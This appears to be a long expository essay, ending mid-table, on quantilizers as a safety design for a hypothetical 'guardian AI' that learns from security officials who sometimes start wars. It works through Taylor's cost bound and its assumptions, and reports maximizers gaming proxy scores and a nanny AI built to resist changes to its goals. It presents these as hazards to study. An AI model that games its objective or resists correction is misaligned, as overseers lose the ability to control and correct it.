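# Quantilizer cost bounds when security interventions have heavy-tailed harms

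## Quantilizers, guardian AI and heavy-tailed harm

A quantilizer is an AI agent designed to pick at random among the better actions a trusted source might take, rather than choose the single best one. Jessica Taylor proposed the design in September 2015, when she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI. The expected harm from a quantilizer is guaranteed to be at most a known multiple of what the trusted source would cause on its own, even for kinds of harm the operators forgot to tell the agent about.

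Much then depends on the trusted source. For many tasks, the natural choice is to let the agent pick from what competent humans would do. This is awkward for security because governments mostly reduce threats by routine means, such as inspections, patrols and negotiation, but occasionally start a war, purge supposed enemies or put a whole population under surveillance. If an AI meant to prevent catastrophes were modelled on that record, its guarantee would rest on average harm, and a handful of terrible decisions may make up most of that average.

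### How a quantilizer picks

The *base distribution* gives the probability that the trusted source would take each possible action. The designers supply a *stated utility*, a score for ranking the actions, which may leave out things people care about. The agent picks from the top share of the base distribution under this ranking, and the *quantile fraction*, q, sets the size of that share. With q = 0.01, the agent picks from the top 1%.

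In a hypothetical example, a government suspects that a foreign laboratory is developing a biological weapon. In such cases, its security officials would wait for more evidence 50% of the time, request an inspection 30% of the time, impose sanctions 15%, sabotage the laboratory 4% and bomb it 1%. The stated utility is the predicted reduction in the threat, which increases with each option in that order.

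| Action | Officials (q = 1) | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspection | 30% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Sanctions | 15% | 30% | 50% | 0 |
| Sabotage | 4% | 8% | 40% | 0 |
| Bombing | 1% | 2% | 10% | 100% |

The column for q = 0.1 includes actions from the highest-ranked down until the officials' probabilities add up to 10%. That covers the 1 point of bombing, the 4 points of sabotage and 5 of the 15 points of sanctions. Multiplying each by ten makes the column sum to 100%.

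At q = 1 the agent imitates the officials. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a *maximizer*, an agent that always takes the action with the highest score. However, Carey (2019) notes in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the limit is the best action within the range of the human demonstrations. The agent therefore never chooses a plan that no official would ever adopt, whatever the value of q.

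A quantilizer takes any action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. At q = 0.1, bombing reaches that limit by going from 1% to 10%, while sanctions stay well under it, going from 15% to 50%. The agent's expected *cost*, meaning the harm that the stated utility leaves out, can therefore be at most 1/q times the officials' expected cost. MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement of Taylor's 2016 workshop paper on the design, gives the figures as 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01.

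### What maximizers do with an incomplete goal

Taylor was willing to accept up to a hundredfold increase in harm because the harm from a maximizer has no upper limit. A maximizer ignores whatever its utility function omits. MIRI's example is an agent whose job is to make money on the stock market and whose utility function has no term for the damage a crash would do. If the most profitable trades would cause a crash, it makes those trades.

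In *Another view of quantilizers*, a January 2016 post, Taylor traced the failure to Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for control. The number of paperclips a factory makes is normally a fair guide to its usefulness to its owner, but a factory that makes an extremely high number is likely to be quite bad for the owner. A maximizer seeks out such extremes, where being accurate on average doesn't make the guide reliable. Taylor then assumed only that the utility function does not err by much *on average over the base distribution*, and let an imaginary adversary place the errors where they would do the most harm. The best policy against that adversary is to quantilize, or to do nothing if even the quantilizer cannot guarantee a result better than inaction.

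Carey gives small-scale examples of the problem. A program that learned to play a boat-racing game circled endlessly to hit the same boost instead of finishing the race, and simulated creatures bred to walk fast grew long legs and fell over. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves more generally that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing an imperfect proxy for what people want brings about catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical number of bits. Such an agent would do better to ignore the proxy, but with its capabilities sufficiently constrained, it can get real use out of the same flawed proxy. The result is about constrained optimization in general, but its lesson is close to Taylor's recommendation of optimizing less hard.

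Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games where the score the agent trained on differed from the score that counted. One maximizer, which earned points for moving a car to the right, parked it on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line. Another, which earned points for leaning forward, toppled over. The quantilizers, which learned from a few hundred to a few thousand recorded human attempts, beat the maximizers on the score that counted in all three games. Compared with plain imitation, they did much better only in the hopping game, at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. These are toy settings, and Carey's learned quantilizers only approximate the ideal one, so the experiments are better evidence that quantilizing avoids the worst of maximizing than that it improves on copying people.

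### Guardian AI

A *guardian AI* is a hypothetical, very capable AI with authority only to prevent catastrophes. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel described an early, similar system, the AI Nanny, in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). It would be perhaps as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a massive contingent of robots. It would block technologies that threatened its mission, avoid anything a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance, resist changes to its own goals, and hand over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Unlike a guardian AI, it would also help to abolish disease and scarcity. His 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a version that permanently prevents the Singularity, the runaway growth of machine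 intelligence.

Goertzel argued for a nanny AI on the grounds that nobody can halt technology, that it lets ever smaller groups do ever greater damage, and that humans are losing the ability to monitor it. He thought a nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could safely remake the world. But the nanny he described is a maximizer. It takes whichever actions it calculates will best achieve its goals, and Goertzel conceded that nobody can specify those goals perfectly. He proposed adding a goal of staying open-minded about having misinterpreted the others, but admitted that the machine might misinterpret that one too. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI* entry, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that building a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a fully friendly AI.

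Quantilizing looks like a way around that objection, because the goal can be incomplete if the base distribution is decent. An agent that chooses from roughly the better actions good security officials might take doesn't need a complete theory of human values, and a good enough result is often all anyone wants when preventing a disaster. Taylor already had this use in mind in the 2015 post, which lists as an open question how an organization might use a conservative agent, such as a quantilizer, to drastically reduce existential risk, for example by shutting down rogue AI projects.

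Goertzel's reply to the worry that a nanny would become a dictator is weak under this design, though. He answered that the corrupting effect of power is "a statement about human psychology, not a general law of intelligent systems". That may be true, but a quantilizer draws its actions from what humans would do, so its base distribution reflects human psychology.

The guardian idea has resurfaced recently, mostly in brief mentions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) imagines several futures, including one in which a U.S. company uses an AI system to solve all the key technical problems of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) while raising AI to a superhuman level. The superhuman system then gets the task of setting up global monitoring for misaligned AI. This scenario is the closest to Goertzel's idea, but it is only a paragraph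 long. In 2026 Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, discussed on social media an AI that would keep swarms of other AIs within bounds, but they gave few details, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis float ‘hall monitor-type’ AI*. An undated funding proposal on Manifund, a site where projects seek grants, cites Goertzel and criticizes the AI safety community for not exploring how to build such a watchdog.

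*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an AI that serves as a guardrail, judging whether a question or an answer carries an unacceptable risk. This guardrail can stop another system's output but has no mandate to stop a laboratory, whereas a guardian AI would. Guardian AI remains hypothetical, as do quantilizers at that scale. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

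### Heavy tails

Adult height follows a bell curve closely enough for a rough calculation. If men average 175 cm with a standard deviation of 7 cm, about one in 3.5 million is taller than 210 cm and about one in a billion is taller than 217 cm. The extra 7 cm makes such heights nearly 300 times rarer, and another 7 cm would cut the odds by an even larger factor. Measuring a few thousand men gives a very good estimate of the average, because no single unmeasured man could change it noticeably.

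Deaths in war, by contrast, have a *heavy tail*, which means that very large values are far more frequent than under a bell curve or an exponential curve. Many wars kill some thousands of people, but the Second World War killed tens of millions. A single war of that size can outweigh a long list of ordinary ones.

Heavy tails have several formal definitions. The most useful one here is the power law, in which the chance of exceeding x is P(X > x) = (m/x)^a for every x above some starting size m. The number a is the *tail index*, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. If a = 1.5, the chance of exceeding a given size falls by a factor of about 32 each time that size increases tenfold. The factor is the same from 100,000 deaths to one million as from one million to ten million, whereas on a bell curve it would keep growing.

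The tail index a also determines whether the average harm is finite. We can sort the events into bands, each covering sizes ten times larger than the band before, with no upper limit on size. If a = 1, events in each band are ten times rarer and ten times worse than in the previous one, so every band adds the same amount to the average, which is therefore infinite. If a is below 1, each band adds more than the one before, so the average is again infinite. The contributions shrink fast enough to have a finite sum only when a is above 1. Real harm has an upper limit because the number of people is finite, but when a is near or below 1, the average depends heavily on that limit.

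Many papers report the exponent of the *density*, the curve that gives the relative frequency of events of each size. That exponent is the tail index plus 1, so confusing the two can reverse the conclusion about whether the average is finite. A density exponent of 2.5 corresponds to a tail index of 1.5 and a finite average, while a density exponent of 1.5 corresponds to a tail index of 0.5 and an average that is infinite unless something caps the size of events.

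In MIRI's examples, the dangerous plan is one that hardly anyone would consider, such as lowering cancer rates by raising the rate of some other fatal illness. The base distribution gives such a plan almost no probability, so the quantilizer seldom picks it. War, however, is an uncommon but established instrument of security policy, so a base distribution drawn from any honest record of that policy includes it. MIRI's announcement lists conditions in which quantilizers do badly, including cases where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If the trusted source occasionally starts wars, a guarantee of "at most 1/q times as costly" may offer little protection.

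## How the cost bound is derived and what it assumes

The proof of the cost bound takes a few lines of arithmetic. It relies on the probability cap, which means a quantilizer takes any action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. Taylor gave the argument in the September 2015 post and followed it with a paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, in AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society* workshop papers.

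### From the cap to the bound

The trusted source takes action i with probability b(i), and the agent takes it with probability s(i). A quantilizer starts at the top of the ranking and sets s(i) to b(i)/q for each action until the total reaches 1. The last action it reaches gets the remaining probability, which may be less than b(i)/q, and all lower-ranked actions get zero. Actions with equal scores can be ranked in any order.

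Under the cap, s(i) is never more than b(i)/q. This is obvious for every action except the last one reached, for which Carey gives a short proof. The base probabilities from the top of the ranking through the last action reached add up to at least q, so dividing them all by q gives a total of at least 1. The leftover probability therefore can't be more than the last action's own b(i)/q. In the example of the suspected weapons laboratory at q = 0.1, bombing gets 10%, sabotage gets 40%, and sanctions get the remaining 50%, which is below their cap of 150%.

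Now write c(i) for the cost of action i. Because a cost is never negative, multiplying both sides of the cap by it keeps the inequality the right way round, so s(i)c(i) is at most b(i)c(i)/q. Adding this up over all the actions gives

s(1)c(1) + s(2)c(2) + … ≤ (b(1)c(1) + b(2)c(2) + …) / q = C/q

The left side is the agent's expected cost, and the bracketed sum on the right is the base cost C. The expected cost is therefore at most C/q, which gives Taylor's factors of 10 for q = 0.1 and 100 for q = 0.01.

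The argument does not use the ranking of actions, so the bound holds even if the stated utility is badly wrong or was written by an enemy. The designers also don't need to know which actions are costly, only the average cost when the trusted source acts.

The agent's expected cost is C/q multiplied by the fraction of the base cost that comes from the selected share. It equals the bound, C/q, if all of the base cost comes from that share, and is zero if none does.

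### A thousand security actions

Suppose that officials choose among 1,000 equally likely security actions. Of these, 900 kill nobody, 99 kill 10 people each, and one is a war that kills 1,000,000. If cost is measured in deaths, the total is 1,000,990, so C is about 1,001 deaths per action. The war accounts for 99.9% of that, and without it C would be just under one death.

The agent's actual expected cost depends on whether its stated utility ranks the war high enough to be in the selected share.

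| q | Cost bound | Highest possible cost, war selected | Highest possible cost, war not selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,010 | 10,010 | 9.9 |
| 0.01 | 100,099 | 100,009 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,990 | 1,000,000 | 10 |

The bound is almost exact if the selected share includes the war, and too high by a factor of a thousand or more if it doesn't. Someone who knows only C can't tell which case applies.

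At q = 0.001 the bound is about 1,001,000 deaths, which is more than the worst available action would cause, so the agent could start the war with certainty and still satisfy its guarantee. The probability cap doesn't help either, since the officials' 0.1% chance of war divided by 0.001 is 100%. At q = 0.01 the cap limits the agent's chance of starting the war to 10%, which is still a hundred times the officials' chance.

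### Why no other strategy has a better guarantee

Taylor proved that no strategy can score as well as the quantilizer with a factor smaller than 100, as long as the designers know nothing about the cost except its average under the base distribution.

A strategy must obey the cap on every action to keep its expected cost within C/q for every possible cost function. If a strategy breaks the cap for some action i, then s(i) is greater than b(i)/q. One possible cost function assigns a cost of 1/b(i) to that action and zero to all others. Under this function, the base distribution's expected cost is b(i) times 1/b(i), which is 1, and the strategy's expected cost is s(i)/b(i), which is more than 1/q. The strategy therefore breaks the bound for this cost function.

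Suppose an agent claims to meet the guarantee for q = 0.01 but starts the war 15% of the time, while the officials start it 0.1% of the time. If the war is the only costly action, the agent's expected cost is 150 times theirs, which exceeds the guaranteed limit of 100 times.

A quantilizer gets the highest expected stated utility possible under the cap. It gives the top-ranked action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to 100%. Any other strategy gives probability to some action while a better-ranked one still has room, and moving that probability up the ranking would raise its expected stated utility or leave it unchanged.

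A maximizer fails this test because it puts all its probability on one action. If the trusted source takes that action one time in a billion, the maximizer's expected cost can be a billion times the base cost. Adding a reward for behaving like a human doesn't fix this. Carey points out that an algorithm that maximizes a weighted sum of a score for results and a score for imitation still settles on a single action. If actions vary continuously, as the force on a steering wheel does, every exact action has a base probability of zero. The base distribution's average cost then puts no limit on the cost of any one action, so the algorithm's loss is also unlimited. To Carey's knowledge, every algorithm published by 2019 for combining optimization with imitation was a variation on this weighted sum.

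The optimality result compares strategies only by how they fare under the worst possible cost function. Real costs aren't chosen by an adversary, and designers who already know that wars are costly could use that knowledge to do better than a plain quantilizer.

### A utility that is accurate on average

In Taylor's second reading of the design, from the January 2016 post, an adversary chooses the errors in the stated utility, provided that their average size over the base distribution is at most k. The adversary gains nothing by underrating actions, so its worst choice is to overrate them by an average of k. The amount of overrating can be treated as a cost, so the same proof shows that the quantilizer's true expected utility is at least its expected stated utility minus k/q.

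Suppose the stated utility is the number of lives an action would save, ignoring the deaths it causes. In the thousand-action example, k is then about 1,001 lives. With that average error, a single action could be overrated by 1,001,000 lives, and a maximizer may pick that action. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an expected error of at most 100,100 lives. To guarantee a better expected result than inaction, the quantilizer should act only if the top 1% of actions would save more than 100,100 lives on average.

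The same arithmetic helps to choose q. Halving q from 0.02 to 0.01 raises the possible loss from about 50,000 lives to about 100,000. The smaller value gives a better guarantee only if the top 1% of actions would save at least 50,000 more lives on average than the top 2%. For a routine threat that is almost certainly false, and the best guarantee may well come from q = 1, which means copying the officials.

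Picking at random protects against errors in a utility function because those errors tend to fall on the options an optimizer prefers. If they were scattered at random, randomizing would not help. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies agents whose reward signal is false in some situations, compares randomizing to shuffling a list before sorting it with Quicksort. Quicksort is fast on most lists but slow on a few, and shuffling prevents anyone from deliberately supplying a list that makes it slow.

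### Taking the best of n

A quantilizer as defined so far needs a full list of actions and their probabilities, which nobody has for anything as varied as security policy. A simple substitute is to draw n actions from the base distribution, score them all and take the highest-scoring one. Programs that use language models commonly do this already, generating n answers to a prompt, scoring them with a second model and returning the best.

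The best-of-n method satisfies the same bound with n in place of 1/q. An action can be chosen only if it appears among the n draws. An action with base probability b appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − b)^n, which is at most nb. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives the same upper bound on how often the method returns a particular answer. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so the expected cost is at most nC.

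In the thousand-action example with n = 100, the war is among the draws in about 9.5% of runs. If it ranks first, the expected number of deaths is about 95,200, slightly below the 100,009 for the quantilizer with q = 0.01. But the method chooses worse actions on average, because more than a third of the time none of the 100 draws is from the top 1%.

Researchers usually measure how far such a method strays from the original model in a different way, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers that the new method gives. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that for best-of-n the KL divergence is at most log(n) − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for n = 100. The paper also gives limits for the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that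 can put more and more weight on the largest ratios. At the extreme, only the largest ratio counts and the limit is log(n), which matches the cap of n on that ratio.

The difference matters for safety because a small KL divergence does not imply a small cap on how much more likely any action can become. Suppose a new policy raises the chance of some disastrous action from one in a billion to 1%, and leaves everything else in proportion. Its KL divergence from the old policy is only about 0.15, far less than best-of-100 may have. But the disastrous action is now ten million times as likely, and if no other action is costly, the expected cost rises by the same factor. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots on people's preferences, usually penalizes KL divergence from an earlier version of the model. That keeps the chatbot's behaviour close to the earlier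 version on average, but it doesn't limit the increase in expected cost as a quantilizer does.

### What the experiments tested

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* contains an early test of quantilization. Its agent explores a small world until it has visited every state, then picks a random state among those with high observed reward and stays there. The paper proves that if at most 0.1% of the states have false rewards and many states are good, the agent's average reward is lower than that of an agent that knows the true rewards by at most about 6% of the maximum. A standard reward-maximizing agent can lose nearly everything under similar conditions. In simulations on small grids, the quantilizing agent collected much more true reward than a standard learning algorithm, but its results varied more between runs. However, this setting has no human base distribution.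 The agent is safe because few of the high observed rewards are false, and nothing similar is known about security actions.

Carey's 2019 experiments, which appear to be the latest dedicated test of quantilizers, added human demonstrations. Carey ranked recordings of people playing three games by the proxy score, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate them. The values of q ranged from 0.5 down to 0.01. Mountain Car used 901 recordings that Carey made by hand. Hopper used 3,835 from Carey and a student volunteer, though the paper's figures for the two players, 1,462 and 2,273, add up to 3,735. Video Pinball used 380 recordings from a public dataset.

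In Pinball, players can trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. Carey gave the agents the ordinary game score but judged them by that score minus a penalty for time spent trapping the ball. The penalty can never raise the true score, so it counts as a cost in the sense the proof requires, and the bound applied in principle. In the other two games, the hidden part of the score could raise or lower the true score, so quantilizers had no guarantee.

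The guarantee doesn't explain the results. The quantilizers clearly beat imitation only in Hopper, where the guarantee didn't apply, and they did slightly worse than imitation in Pinball, where it did. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is true of the maximizers but not of imitation.

Carey attributes the Hopper result to the top recordings being better. In the human recordings, leaning forward went along with moving well, so the proxy worked well within the range of human play. Sample size may explain part of the failure in Pinball. The top 1% of 380 recordings is fewer than four games, which isn't much for a neural network to learn from.

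None of the games contained a rare disaster. The worst a human player did was lose, so the experiments provide little evidence about a base distribution that includes a war.

### What the proof takes for granted

The derivation uses five assumptions, and they are more demanding for a guardian AI than for a program that plays pinball.

The bound covers a single decision, but a guardian would act many times, and MIRI warns in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Even one decision can have lasting effects if it hands control to another system. A well-known objection to agents that aim for "good enough" is that building a maximizer is a very effective way to get a good enough result. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation is bizarre under the base distribution. More precisely, the cap makes the agent at most 1/q times as likely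 to delegate as the officials would be.

That is reassuring only if officials rarely delegate decisions to software. If they do so routinely, the cap allows the guardian to do the same. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems for agents that are part of the world they act on, adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. The harm from delegating then depends on what the successor does, and the officials' record may predict that poorly.

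The designers must also know the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. In practice, it comes from a model trained on records of what people did. Such a model will be wrong in places, and its errors change the cap in proportion. If the officials would start a war one time in 1,000 but the model puts it at one in 200, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can start the war 50% of the time rather than 10%. In the thousand-action example, that raises the possible cost from about 100,000 deaths to about 500,000. An error of 0.4 percentage points would matter little for a common action, but here it makes the modelled probability five times the true one, and the possible cost grows by the same factor.

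The proof also assumes that an action has the same cost whether an official or an AI takes it. A sanctions threat might be harmless from a government that its rivals understand but dangerous from an AI that they don't, and in that case the officials' record understates C.

Next, the average cost C must be finite, and the designers need some idea of its size. If C is infinite, so is the bound, and it places no limit on the agent's expected cost. If C is finite but unknown, the bound is still true, but nobody can use it to decide whether a given q is safe. *Embedded Agency* describes the danger that, as designers make the selection stricter, performance seems to improve while the risk rises until the system fails, possibly suddenly. The improvement gives them no information about C. The cap itself holds even when C is infinite, because it doesn't involve costs.

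The size of C also depends on what the trusted source can do. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the safe baseline is a policy chosen with no knowledge of the world, such as an untrained neural network controlling a robot. The robot falls over and is too incompetent to do much good or harm. Security officials, by contrast, can move armies, and a quantilizer that learns from them draws on the same abilities that make their worst decisions so destructive.

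Finally, the bound assumes that costs are never negative. The proof multiplies the cap by each action's cost, and a negative cost would reverse the inequality. The assumption is reasonable when the cost is a count of deaths, but harder to justify when the stated utility leaves out benefits as well as harms, because the benefits can then offset the harms in the average and make C look small.

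## What counts as the cost of a security action

The cost bound holds for any cost that is never negative, so the proof doesn't settle which harms to count or what to compare them with. Taylor's 2015 post gives one example of a definition. The cost of an action a is its expected loss relative to doing nothing, or zero if there is no loss:

c(a) = max{0, E[V(do nothing)] − E[V(a)]}

Here V is the true utility, which covers everything people care about, and E is the expected value. For a program that trades shares, doing nothing is a natural baseline because it harms nobody. A security agency that does nothing may let an attack go ahead, so many of its actions both cause and prevent harm.

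### Harm caused and harm prevented

Suppose an armed group will kill 5,000 people unless somebody stops it. Officials would tighten border controls 90% of the time, launch a raid 9% of the time, and go to war 1% of the time. Tighter border controls halve the death toll. The raid kills 300 bystanders and leaves the group unharmed. The war kills 3,000 people and removes the threat.

| Action | Probability | Deaths caused | Deaths prevented | Taylor's cost | Net cost |
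|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border controls | 90% | 0 | 2,500 | 0 | −2,500 |
| Failed raid | 9% | 300 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| War | 1% | 3,000 | 5,000 | 0 | −2,000 |
| Average | | 57 | 2,300 | 27 | −2,243 |

With q = 0.01, the bound is 5,700 deaths if the designers count deaths caused, and 2,700 if they use Taylor's definition. If they put the net cost into the formula, they get −224,300, which would mean saving more than 224,000 people when only 5,000 are in danger. The formula can give this impossible result because the proof of the bound fails for negative costs.

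Taylor's definition gives the war a cost of zero because it saves more people than it kills. That is defensible if the threat estimate is right. If the group would have killed only 500 people, the war kills 2,500 more people than it saves, and C should include that harm. Governments that start wars usually claim that the threat justified them, so a cost function based on their threat estimates will leave out many of their worst decisions.

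Counting only the deaths caused avoids this. The stated utility already includes the war's benefit in reducing the threat, and the designers can compare that benefit with the cost when they choose q. However, the bound is looser because it leaves out any benefits that the stated utility misses.

Medicine has a similar distinction. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% of patients survive, but doctors favour the first, which never kills. Under the second, a tenth of all patients die who would have lived without treatment.

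Taylor's formula gives both treatments a cost of zero because it averages over outcomes before applying the floor. Richens and colleagues apply the floor to each possible outcome before averaging, so a patient killed by the drug counts as harm even when the drug saves more people than it kills. They prove that an action's gain over the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. Both treatments gain 0.3 (0.3 − 0 for the safer one and 0.4 − 0.1 for the deadlier one), so an agent that maximizes expected utility is indifferent between them.

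Harm is hard to attribute to an action because nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. In this example, the survival statistics are the same for both treatments, and we can conclude from them only that each kills at most 20% of patients. Similarly, a historian who counts the dead after a war still can't tell how many of them a different policy would have saved. Since an overestimate of C leaves the bound true, it is cautious to attribute to an action every death that plausibly resulted from it.

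The harm also depends on the default outcome against which an action is compared. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) gives an example in which a person can choose a guaranteed outcome worth 0.5 or a gamble that yields 0 with probability p, where p is below one half, and 1 otherwise. The gamble has the higher expected utility. If the default is worth 0.5, the guaranteed outcome does no harm and the gamble has an expected harm of 0.5p. If the default is worth 1, the guaranteed outcome does a harm of 0.5 and the gamble has an expected harm of p, so the gamble is less harmful. For a government, "doing nothing" could mean keeping its existing patrols or withdrawing them, and C depends on which is chosen as the default.

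### Butterfly effects

Taylor also worried that most ordinary actions might be either very good or very bad, because small events have large consequences later. For example, whether an official returns a phone call before or after lunch could, through a long chain of accidents, determine whether a war breaks out ten years later. The official can't foresee this, so the two choices seem equally good. A superintelligent AI might be able to foresee it, and would then calculate very different expected costs for the two choices.

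If the officials' expected cost is high but an equally high expected benefit cancels it out, a quantilizer may keep most of the cost and lose the benefit. This is the reasoning behind MIRI's warning about ordinary actions with very high or very low expected utility.

Suppose officials are equally likely to take any of 1,000 actions. Half of the actions would each kill 1,000 people, the other half would each save 1,000, and the stated utility counts neither effect. The officials cause no net loss of life on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the ten actions with the highest stated utility, and if all ten are harmful, it kills 1,000 people every time it acts.

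That requires a stated utility that favours the harmful half. If the ranking is unrelated to the hidden effects, the top ten will on average contain as many good actions as bad ones, and the expected harm is about zero. A threat score might well be biased, though, because intimidating a rival can reduce one threat while creating others. Taylor left open how serious the problem is in practice.

### A bound that allows for hidden benefits

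Carey extended Taylor's guarantee to cases where the stated utility leaves out benefits as well as harms, provided that no action's hidden benefit exceeds some limit c. If k is the officials' average net cost, the quantilizer's expected net cost is at most

k/q + (1 − q)c/q

To prove this, we add c to the net cost of every action. The new costs are all nonnegative, so the ordinary bound applies and gives (k + c)/q. Subtracting c gives the formula above.

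Suppose k = 0, so the officials' expected net cost is zero, and no action saves more than 1,000 lives that the stated utility does not count. With q = 0.01, the bound is 0.99 × 1,000 / 0.01, or 99,000 lives. Officials who save 1,000 uncounted lives 99% of the time and kill 99,000 people 1% of the time have an expected net cost of exactly zero. If the disastrous action has the highest score, the quantilizer takes it every time and reaches the bound.

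Subtracting the benefits from the cost doesn't improve the guarantee here. The officials in this example cause 990 deaths per action on average, and dividing that by 0.01 also gives 99,000. Carey's version is useful when the designers know only the net figure.

The bound depends on the largest hidden benefit rather than the average one, so heavy-tailed benefits weaken it as well. If one routine action might prevent a war that would kill a million people, c is 1,000,000 and the bound at q = 0.01 rises to 99 million lives. The historical record is also hard to use to limit c, because wars that never happened leave little trace.

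Carey proved that if hidden value has no limit in either direction, only pure imitation keeps any guarantee. Suppose the officials choose equally often between two options and the agent chooses the first one 51% of the time. The first could have a hidden harm of M lives and the second a hidden benefit of M lives. The officials' expected net cost is zero, while the agent's is 0.02M lives, and M can be any size. The same construction works against every strategy whose probabilities differ from the officials'.

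Carey also considered the case where hidden harm is limited but hidden benefit is not. The best guarantee then comes from either maximizing or imitating, never from a q in between. Setting both limits at the whole population, about eight billion lives, gives a guarantee that no designer could use.

A later result allows hidden value in both directions on different terms. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the stated score has a correlation of r with the true value across the behaviour of a trusted base policy, where r is above zero. They then prove that

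true gain ≥ (1/r) × (score gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

Both gains are relative to the base policy and in standard deviations. The χ² term measures how far the agent's behaviour departs from the base policy's. For a quantilizer making one decision, χ² is at most 1/q − 1, which is 99 at q = 0.01.

If the scores follow a bell curve, the top 1% average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, and the right-hand side is positive only if the correlation r is above about 0.96. For the top 10%, r must exceed about 0.81, and few people would claim either correlation for a threat score.

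Rare disasters make the result even harder to use. The standard deviation is infinite for a power law with a tail index of 2 or less, so the theorem doesn't cover some cases where the average cost is finite and Taylor's bound still applies. In the thousand-action example from the previous section, the standard deviation is about 31,600 deaths, more than 30 times the average. A score that put the war far above everything else would correlate negatively with the true value, so the theorem wouldn't apply.

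### The harm if the guardian acts

Historical records show the harm that officials did. The bound needs the harm that would follow if the guardian took the same actions as often as the officials do. If g(i) is the harm when the guardian takes action i, then

C = b(1)g(1) + b(2)g(2) + …

The probabilities come from people and the harms from a machine that nobody has built, so no record contains both.

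The human record can understate C if the agent would carry out orders more fully than people did. Suppose officials order the detention of 100,000 suspects 1% of the time, but only 1,000 are detained because the police are short of staff and some local commanders ignore the order. The recorded average is 10 detentions per action, which gives a bound of 1,000 at q = 0.01. A guardian with the worldwide surveillance and robots of Goertzel's AI Nanny could detain all 100,000. Each order would then do a hundred times more harm, raising C to 1,000 detentions and the bound to 100,000, even though the agent still obeys the probability cap.

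The record can also overstate C. Armies kill people by hitting the wrong targets and coordinating poorly, and a more competent guardian might fight the same war with a tenth of the deaths. In the thousand-action example, that would reduce C from about 1,001 deaths to about 101. But designers who use the lower figure are relying on the agent's skill and restraint, which they can't check in advance. Using the higher of the two estimates for each action is safer.

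Changed circumstances have a similar effect, and the arrival of a guardian would be a large change. If the disease in the example from Richens and colleagues became milder and killed only 10% of untreated patients, 4% of patients would die on the safer treatment and still 20% on the deadlier one. Someone who had seen only the old survival rates would have no reason to prefer either. Richens and colleagues prove that algorithms unable to reason about what would otherwise have happened are bound to choose harmful policies after certain changes of this kind.

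Designers can partly deal with this by describing actions by their results. If the base distribution lists "detain 1,000 people" and "detain 100,000 people" separately, and officials almost never detain 100,000, the cap keeps that action rare for the guardian too.

Experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues support the idea. In one simulation, an agent gave diabetic patients slightly less insulin than the base policy did, because its score penalized the price of insulin. The patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. In a simulated pandemic, the score left out the political cost of some lockdown decisions. An unrestrained agent got −29.6 on the true measure, against −12.3 for the base policy. Penalizing the agent for choosing different *actions* from the base policy only brought it back to about the base policy's level. Penalizing it for reaching different *states* raised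 its result to between −11.7 and −10.2, depending on the penalty.

Describing security actions by their results has limits because the designers would have to predict those results before the guardian acted, including how other governments would react. Very detailed descriptions would also make almost every action unique, leaving too little data to estimate how often officials take it.

### Deaths, prisons and surveillance on one scale

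So far, cost has mostly meant the number of deaths. Security actions also imprison people, end political freedoms and put populations under surveillance. Adding these harms together requires a weight for each.

In the following example, a death counts as 40 years of life lost, and a year in prison counts as half a year lost. The last two columns differ only in the weight given to a year under surveillance.

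| Action | Probability | Harm | Share of C if a year watched = 1 day of life | Share of C if a year watched = 2 months of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 0.1% | 1,000,000 deaths | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mass arrests | 0.5% | 100,000 people jailed for 5 years | 31 | 31 |
| Mass surveillance | 1% | 50 million people watched for a year | 34 | 2,083 |

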